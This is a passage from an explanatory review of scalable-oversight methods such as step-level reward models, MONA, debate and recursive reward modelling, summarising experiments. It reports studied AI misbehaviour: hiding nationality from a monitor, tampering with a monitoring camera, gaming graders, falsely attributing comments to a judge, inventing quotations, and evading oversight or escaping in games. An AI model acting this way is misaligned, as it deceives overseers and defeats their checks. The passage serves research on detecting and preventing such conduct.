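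They generated training data for reward models in the same way, with Llama 3.1 8B as the agent and GPT-4o in place of the human critic. The reward models then chose among 30 complete runs per question. On runs by the original Llama model, the process reward model picked a correct answer 42.7% of the time and the outcome reward model 23.9%. On runs by a Llama model trained on the corrected trajectories, the process reward model reached 60.3%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome reward model.

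That lead depends heavily on how the step scores are combined into one score for the run. Nath and colleagues tried four rules on the fine-tuned agent's runs. The middle column shows the result of each rule for an invented run whose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95.

| Rule | Score of the example run | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Highest step score | 0.95 | 60.3% |
| Average | 0.68 | 25.7% |
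| Lowest step score | 0.20 | 23.7% |
| Product | 0.17 | 23.1% |

With any rule except taking the highest step score, the process reward model would have been far behind the outcome reward model, which scored roughly 49% on these runs. Nath and colleagues explain that the average and the lowest score penalise runs that recovered from a mistake, while the product favours short runs. But taking the highest score ignores every bad step, including an invented figure, if another step looks excellent. The highest-scoring step also tended to come late in the run, when it is easier to see whether the task will succeed, so the process reward model's winning scores may have reflected outcomes more than process. The comparison also somewhat favours this model, because Nath and colleagues chose the best rule, and the best of four ways of labelling steps, using the same test questions.

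The reward model was also trained on runs in which the critic had repaired each mistake before the agent went on, but it later had to judge runs that nobody had repaired. This is a form of covariate shift, the problem that DAgger addresses for students, but here it affects the supervisor.

Nath and colleagues also asked 16 models to choose between a faulty step and its human correction. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, at 80.2%, while GPT-4o, which had labelled the training data, scored about 72% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6%. Models newer than these, which date from 2024, might score higher, but the task was easier than live supervision because the judge knew that one of the two steps was worse.

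### How well models label an agent's steps

Without a second step to compare, models still label most steps correctly, but they often miss the first error. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 runs, with five different agents attempting each of 200 tasks in factual questions, web research, tool calls and customer service. Experts labelled all 8,509 steps:

- +1 for a correct step that advances the task
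- 0 for a reasonable step that achieves little, such as opening a valid link to a page that turns out to be missing
- −1 for a wrong or harmful step

The middle label keeps agents from losing credit for sensible exploration. After an error, each later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

The labels show how often outcome supervision would be wrong about individual steps. In successful runs on factual questions, 14% of the steps were wrong, while 64% of the steps in failed runs on the tool-call tasks were right.

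Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges, including these:

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

(A judge also gets credit in the last column for recognising that a run has no errors.)

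The best score for labelling steps is close to what people achieve. Two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, though both had seen suggested labels from three models. A separate group working without suggestions matched the final labels on 84.1% of steps in 100 of the runs. Newer models may well have closed the remaining gap with people. Locating the first error is harder than labelling steps but probably more useful for training, because that is the step the agent most needs to change.

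Gemini and the Qwen model both gave +1 too readily. The prompted critics in the CAST experiment instead objected to far too many valid actions. False alarms are most harmful during a run, while leniency is worse in training because it rewards the agent for its mistakes.

Step labels were most useful when combined with a judgment of the outcome. Fan and colleagues had judges choose among eight runs for each of a set of GAIA questions. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode chose by predicted success, 56.6% of its choices were right. When it used step labels to choose among the runs it expected to succeed, 64.2% were right. The percentages imply a test of only 53 questions, so the gain was four questions. However, all five judges improved when they used both kinds of information.

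Qwen3-4B solved the fewest tasks of any agent in the benchmark, but it had a fairly high share of correct steps because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had fewer chances to go wrong. Training that rewards this share could teach other agents to give up early too.

### Why outcomes reveal less about early steps

Since step labels are expensive and imperfect, developers might prefer to collect a very large number of final results and let training work out which steps mattered. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a limit on this approach. Suppose the aim is to learn from final results alone whether step $t$ of an $H$-step run was good or bad. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the state of the task is, immediately after that step, in the two cases. (Technically it is a χ² divergence, which is zero if the cases are indistinguishable.) Each later step preserves at most a share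 $\eta$ of the difference, because good and bad states can lead to the same next state. At most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is left at the end, so telling the cases apart with a total error rate of $\epsilon$ takes at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

labelled runs. For illustration, suppose that a run is always either on track or off track, and has a 5% chance of switching at each step. Then $\eta = (1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.81$. With $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it takes at least 270 or so runs to judge a step 20 steps before the end, and about 18,500 to judge one 40 steps before the end.

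Turning the formula round gives the critical horizon, the furthest a step can be from the end if $n$ runs are to be enough:

$$H_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\ln\left(n\Delta^2/(1-\epsilon)^2\right)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

In one of Emadi's examples, a million runs reach back about 110 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only 32 if it is 0.7. Doubling the number of runs adds fewer than seven steps, even in the first case. Restarting many runs from the same point doesn't get round the limit either, because their results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, any number of restarts is worth at most ten independent runs. Checking some intermediate steps helps, since each check gives a fresh signal about the steps just before it. Emadi shows that spacing the checks evenly is best if every step loses information at the same rate.

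The proof assumes that some information disappears at every step, which isn't true of all errors. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, the loss may be just as visible 100 steps later. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* was also more favourable to outcome labels, proving that they need at most polynomially more data than step labels if the training runs give good enough coverage of the situations other policies would reach. Emadi's setting violates that condition, because the coverage requirement grows exponentially with the length of the run.

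By the same calculation, each step that cannot be judged from final results has little effect on the chance of success. The limit is therefore less serious for an agent's success rate than it first appears, although many small losses can add up. It remains serious for faults that matter in themselves, such as an invented figure in a report that happens to reach the right conclusion.

### Approval without credit for later outcomes

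Emadi treats the weak connection between early steps and final results as an obstacle to learning. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately remove that connection. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training program credits each step with its own reward and the rewards that follow. An agent can therefore learn to take an early step because it makes a later check easier to pass.

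A research agent might summarise its sources and then write a report, which a supervisor checks against the summary. A summary that overstates the evidence makes an overconfident report look well supported. The report's higher score can then outweigh a slightly lower score for the summary. Rewarding individual steps doesn't prevent this, because training still adds up the rewards.

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The two methods train the agent's choice at step $t$ to maximise

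$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three artificial settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write valid but easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, which used the same rewards, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

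In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from the summaries. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to let nationality influence the tone of its summaries, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made almost no difference to the model's decisions, and its score was about the best possible without that information. In the third setting, a simple grid world with longer runs, an agent given ordinary training learned to interfere with the camera that monitored its work, while an agent trained with MONA did not.

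The results are encouraging, but both language-model settings had only two steps, and all three settings were designed to make the problem appear. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The agent can still earn more reward by making a step look better to the overseer than it is.

MONA requires the overseer to judge a step by the effects it can foresee, without using what happened afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden use of nationality came back. This result raises a concern about methods such as Critical Step Optimization, which keeps a correction only if the run then succeeds, and so could favour a step that succeeds by misleading a later check. The overseer also has to divide the work into steps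 small enough to evaluate, which could be difficult with a very capable agent.

The agent won't learn a good strategy, however, if the overseer can't see the point of its steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Many of an agent's best ideas could look like blunders to a much weaker supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. They present it as preparation for agents whose cheating people can't reliably detect.

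### Learning to please the grader

MONA removes the reward for misleading later checks, but it still trains the agent to win approval. The agent could learn to do good work, or to predict what the grader will approve and supply that. Both earn the same reward as long as the grader judges correctly, so scores on ordinary tasks don't show which one the agent has learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders.

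Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing a task at any cost, while the developer's leadership values honesty. The second copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership values completing a task at any cost. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The second copy should break the promise more often if the model acts on what its developer wants, and the first copy should if it acts on what the grader rewards.

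The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late snapshot broke it 87% of the time in the completion case and 9% in the honesty case. The late snapshot already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main change came from learning that the grader preferred honesty.

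The trend was similar for harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 tests, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or leadership as training continued, but their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Direct training in cheating had a larger effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in another model, gpt-oss-120b.

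The result doesn't seem to hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One replication on one model isn't enough to explain why. Højmark and colleagues studied a grader that scores a model's output, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about supervisors that score each step. Still, such a supervisor gives an agent many more opportunities per run to learn what earns approval.

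A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem in agents that train on many kinds of task. It led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at the start. Intuitively, if 1,000 training updates are spread over 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets about ten updates, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could benefit from all 1,000. Arguments of this kind have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which should make such arguments easier to test.

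Developers usually give an agent more varied training when it has learned the wrong lesson from a narrow set of tasks, but here that could make the problem worse. Correcting the grader's mistakes would help on tasks where developers can find them. Developers could also keep a second supervisor out of training and use it only to check the results, so that the agent is never rewarded for satisfying it. But an agent that has learned to look for a grader in every task may try to please the second supervisor too.

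## Debate between models

An agent trained on a supervisor's scores can learn to win the supervisor's approval without doing the task well, and a supervisor weaker than the agent may not notice. Debate gives the supervisor the help of a second model that is as capable as the agent and is rewarded for finding fault with it. The two models argue, the supervisor judges which one wins, and training rewards the winner. There is good evidence that debate helps judges who lack information the debaters have. The evidence is more mixed for judges who are simply less capable than the debaters, and most experiments have used single questions instead of long agent runs.

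### How the game works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the debater whose statements were the most true and useful. The game is zero-sum, so a model can train by debating a copy of itself. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. For an agent that acts in an environment, Irving and colleagues suggest one training debate per action.

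The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one contradiction. If the claim is true, honesty is the best strategy for both sides.

Suppose the heat-pump report goes to a debate. Alice defends the claim that the Birch 80 uses 1,900 kWh over the winter, and Bob objects that the agent made the figure up. Alice says it comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Bob replies that the agent opened only one data sheet, for the Birch 60, and that the figure isn't on it, so the judge can settle the dispute by looking at one page.

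A step-level supervisor could catch that mistake too. Debate should matter more for an error that takes engineering knowledge to notice, such as a bad extrapolation from mild weather to hard frost. Bob could object that the efficiency falls in the cold, Alice could deny that this happens with this model, and Bob could point to the efficiency at −15°C on the data sheet. The judge would never have thought to ask about the cold but can compare the two numbers.

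### Why a limited judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, $H$ can solve only the problems in the class P. If one model supplies a solution for it to check, it can handle NP, which includes many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. With two debaters, Alice wins on question $q$ if she has a good statement for every reply Bob could make:

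$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here $x_0$ and $x_2$ are Alice's statements and $x_1$ is Bob's. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below $2^{200}$, too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many of them are below the halfway point. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After about 200 halvings, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

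The theorem assumes that Bob always knows which half is wrong, that training produces perfect play, and that the judge gets the final check right. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and list ways it could fail with people. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes a proposal that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

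Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. The liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4%.

### Flaws that nobody can find

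Bob has to find a flaw to expose it, and Alice may be able to make that very hard. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so they know that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false. But to say which, Bob would have to find a factor, and modern encryption relies on that being practically impossible.

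In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard pieces, and the honest debater loses despite knowing that there is a mistake somewhere. Elizabeth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had arisen naturally in debate experiments. It could easily affect agents too. A long forecast might rest on 50 plausible assumptions, with every sign that the total is wrong but no easy way to tell which assumption is wrong.

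One earlier solution requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check, which gives up most of the savings that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change Bob's job. In prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) still splits the claim into subclaims, but Bob (the estimator) only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until it reaches one that a person can judge. In the last round Alice receives

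$$a\,(o - p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability, $o$ is 1 if the person finds the subclaim true and 0 if not, and $a$ is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if Alice said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose a report makes ten claims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. In ordinary debate, Bob has to pick the false claim, and has a 10% chance of getting it right. In the new game, Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says "too low", her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Bob also gives the whole report a 0% chance of being correct, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

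However, this also lets Bob defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts, so the guarantee for honest provers requires the argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support it has $\rho = 4$, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A chain of 50 steps that must all be right has $\rho = 50$.

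An honest prover can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims. With one level, that is 1/16 for the drug claim but only 1/2,500 for the chain, which provides very little reward signal for training. Splitting the chain into nested halves lowers $\rho$ to 2 but adds levels. The method therefore suits agents poorly, since their tasks often depend on every step being right. If no stable argument exists, the method may reject a true claim. The guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't need stability, but the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem. The method still needs testing with real models.

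### Judges who haven't read the story

Most early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a story but could see only the debaters' arguments and short verified quotations from the story.

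They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories with language models as debaters. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Debaters | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
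|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Models (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models (Khan and colleagues) | Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the first experiment, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the debates that misled the judge, and the consultant had obscured the evidence in 52% of the consultancies that did. A stronger debater might not miss these points, while a stronger consultant might be better at obscuring the evidence. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they selected arguments for persuasiveness, with judges becoming more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive and less accurate as consultants did.

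However, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, since it forces the expert to defend a wrong answer half the time, and most chatbots are wrong less often than that. Consultancy still resembles ordinary chatbot use, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, because a user usually questions one model about one answer.

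### Judges who can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate both when the judge hadn't read the story and needed evidence, and when the judge was less capable than the debaters and might not understand the evidence even with all of it available. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and several models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every set. They also compared debate with a more demanding baseline, in which the judge answers the question alone.

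When only the debaters could see the source text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better still when they read the text themselves. On mathematics, science, logic and other questions with no hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over answering alone:

- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemma 7B did worse, probably because it was too weak to follow the arguments.
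- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, also did worse.

Debate was more useful for detecting a model's own mistakes. When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When a debater could also choose its answer but faced an opponent, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected a few more right ones.

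Newer models have produced larger gains, but only in some pairings. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defend its solution. A critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves, based on a review of transcripts.

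| Debaters and judge | Change in points | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the top three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the bottom two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarised what it had read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair. Still, Elasky and colleagues make a useful suggestion to test, before relying on debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks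 what the critic says.

People may judge debates better than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries and recorded what the judges believed beforehand. Debate helped people reach the right answer, especially those who were less confident at the start. Its effect on weaker models ranged from significant improvements to declines.

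The opponent seems to matter for people too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked with a single model that argued for either a true or a false claim. When they were unsure of the answer, the model was as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. False claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident in the correct answer, but confidence was a poor guide to correctness, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. This is evidence that lying is not much harder than telling the truth without an opponent to refute the lie.

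### Training models to debate

The experiments described so far used debate to reach a verdict, but Irving and colleagues proposed it as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this use on difficult mathematics problems. One Gemini model learned to play two roles, writing a solution as Alice and a short critique of it as Bob. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

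Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, whose approval kept rising while the accuracy of her answers fell. She began adding comments to her solutions that were falsely attributed to the judge or another reviewer. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob and reached 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two.

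The stability is more valuable than the two extra points because, on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials with no length limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so Kenton, Janzer and colleagues set limits of up to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply helped compensate for the weaker judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's accuracy rose but Bob increasingly won with spurious objections.

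The judge was also only modestly less capable than the trained model. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, compared with about 75% for the trained model. This put it in a much better position than a judge that cannot do the work at all.

### Wider capability gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows. They had models of different abilities play four games, each with one side trying to evade oversight and the other trying to provide it. They measured ability by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a player's chance of winning depends on the difference in ratings:

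$$P(\text{supervisor wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{evader}} - E_{\text{supervisor}})/400}}$$

A supervisor rated 400 points lower than its opponent would win about 9% of the time. But these ratings apply to a particular game, and a model's general ability can matter more for one side than the other. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted lines relating general ability to skill on each side of each game, then estimated the chance of successful oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability.

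| Game | The supervisor's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The supervisor | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | The supervisor | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious code in a program | The evader | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The supervisor | 9.4% |

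Debate's estimated success rate is far higher than those of the other three methods, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, and the other games are much harder to win by luck. The estimates therefore give little reason to trust any of the four methods at this gap.

The estimates account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Smaller gaps in strength between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed, and three stages with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 73% of the time. In all four games, the estimated chance of success generally fell as the total gap between the first and last models widened.

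The exact percentages are uncertain. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The debate results used 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one set the judges barely improved with general ability. In the coding game, more capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked but no better at hiding them. Engels and colleagues also prompted the models to be deceptive, so the results may not apply to a model that has learned deception in training.

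### How debate differs from checking each step

In debate, an opponent as capable as the agent searches for errors that a step-level supervisor would have to find itself. This is debate's main advantage when the agent is stronger than its supervisor, but an opponent that is a copy of the agent may share its blind spots. The opponent also has an incentive to object to everything. In the mathematics experiment, Bob rarely conceded by the end of training, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The judge therefore has to deal with false alarms, which were very damaging in the CAST experiment.

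The judge in a debate needs to understand only the claim in dispute, while a step-level supervisor must understand every step it approves. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a schedule with one conflict among 100 requirements. A person who checks one requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the conflict, but a good opponent can point straight to it. However, even a small claim can be hard to judge out of context. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges' opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

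Debate normally produces a verdict, while a step-level supervisor can correct the work. Bob can win by showing that the 1,900 kWh figure has no source, without finding the right one. In the original game both sides propose answers, so the judge of a debate about an agent's next action could at least choose the better of two. In the 2026 experiments the judge only accepted or rejected one solution, which would give an agent in training only a score.

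It is not yet known whether debate works on an agent's trajectory. Syed and colleagues consider it too early to rank debate against process reward models for agents in real use. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues name summaries of coding agents' runs among the tasks that most need debate, but they tested only mathematics. Elasky and colleagues leave tasks with many turns to future work. Their results do suggest starting with a single critique, which takes less compute than a full debate and gave the judge nearly all the benefit.

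## Recursive reward modelling and critique models

Recursive reward modelling gives the judge AI assistants, whereas debate has two models argue against each other in front of the judge. People train models on tasks they can grade, then use those models to help them grade harder tasks. The full scheme is still mostly a proposal, but developers have built and deployed its first stage, a model that criticises another model's work. These critics find many errors that people miss, but they also report errors that don't exist. There is little evidence that they help when nobody knows the right answer.

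### Learning a reward from people's judgments

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from reward modelling. A person rates or compares some of an agent's results, and a reward model learns to predict those judgments. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to produce results that the reward model scores highly. The person needs to recognise a good result, but doesn't need to rate every run or know how to do the task.

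People have to keep rating while the agent learns. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. Further ratings can close a loophole like this, but only if the raters can see that something is wrong. That is difficult if the result is a change to a corporate network, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take years to appear.

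Recursive reward modelling is meant for tasks whose results a person cannot easily rate alone. The person first trains an agent $A_1$ on a task simple enough to rate without help. At each later stage $k$, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the person rate the results of agent $A_k$. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, someone would have to read a great many novels. Helper agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each job is easier than writing the novel, and most educated people could do it.

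The plan works only if evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this assumption with an analogy to complexity theory that Irving and colleagues also used for debate. In Leike and colleagues' version, each additional level of helpers takes the place of an additional turn in the debate.

### Grading the heat-pump report

Suppose the homeowner wants to train an agent to compare heat pumps but can't judge the engineering. One helper finds the source passage for each figure, and the homeowner can grade its work by reading the passage. Another reads a pump's efficiency at a given outdoor temperature from its data sheet, which the homeowner can grade by looking at the table. With both helpers, the homeowner can reject the invented 1,900 kWh figure and notice when a report uses mild-weather efficiency for January.

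Now suppose the data-sheet helper has learned to read the 7°C column even when asked about other temperatures. The homeowner trusts it, and so gives good ratings to reports that ignore the cold and bad ratings to correct ones. The reward model learns this preference, and the agent that writes the reports learns to satisfy it. If that agent later helps to evaluate a harder job, such as planning the heating for a whole street, the mistake affects those ratings too. By then, using the 7°C figures looks like the normal way to compare heat pumps, and nobody checks which column they came from.

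A missing check can do similar damage. Leike and colleagues warn that the helpers must together evaluate everything that matters about the result, because training can push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for gaps.

They leave open whether errors would accumulate from level to level. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let $e_k$ be the share of judgments that are wrong at level $k$, $a$ the share that go wrong for new reasons, and $b$ the average number of errors that each error at the level below causes:

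$$e_k = a + b\,e_{k-1}$$

If $a$ is 2% and $b$ is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4%, however many levels there are. If $b$ is 1.2 instead, the error rate reaches 52% after ten levels. People and other helpers keep $b$ low when they catch a helper's mistakes before the next agent trains on them. Reinforcement learning can push $b$ above 1, because an agent that discovers a mistake in its ratings may exploit it at every opportunity.

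### Iterated amplification, and how much anyone has tried

Iterated amplification is a closely related proposal in which helpers produce answers instead of evaluating them. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a question into smaller ones, passes these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies better helpers in the next round. With recursive reward modelling, the agent can find a result that neither the person nor the helpers could have put together, as long as they can rate it. Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation.

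Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned to solve them almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. But a fixed program was used in place of a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up real work.

Researchers have hardly tried the full recursion on realistic tasks. They have mostly built the first level, in which one model criticises a result and a person uses the critique to judge it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues called this only the first step of recursive reward modelling. They did not know when a second step would be appropriate, or whether critiques would work for this purpose.

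### Early critics of summaries

In an early test, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) asked people to look for flaws in summaries of texts a few pages long. People given eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked without them.

That could just mean people accepted bad critiques. To find out, Saunders and colleagues asked some summary writers to plant a hard-to-detect flaw. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with help. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted objections valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra objections were about as sound as the rest.

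The study is better evidence about saving time than about overcoming a lack of ability. Participants were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, and a careful reader could probably have found most of the flaws. There was also no capability gap between critic and writer, since the same model wrote the critiques and many of the summaries.

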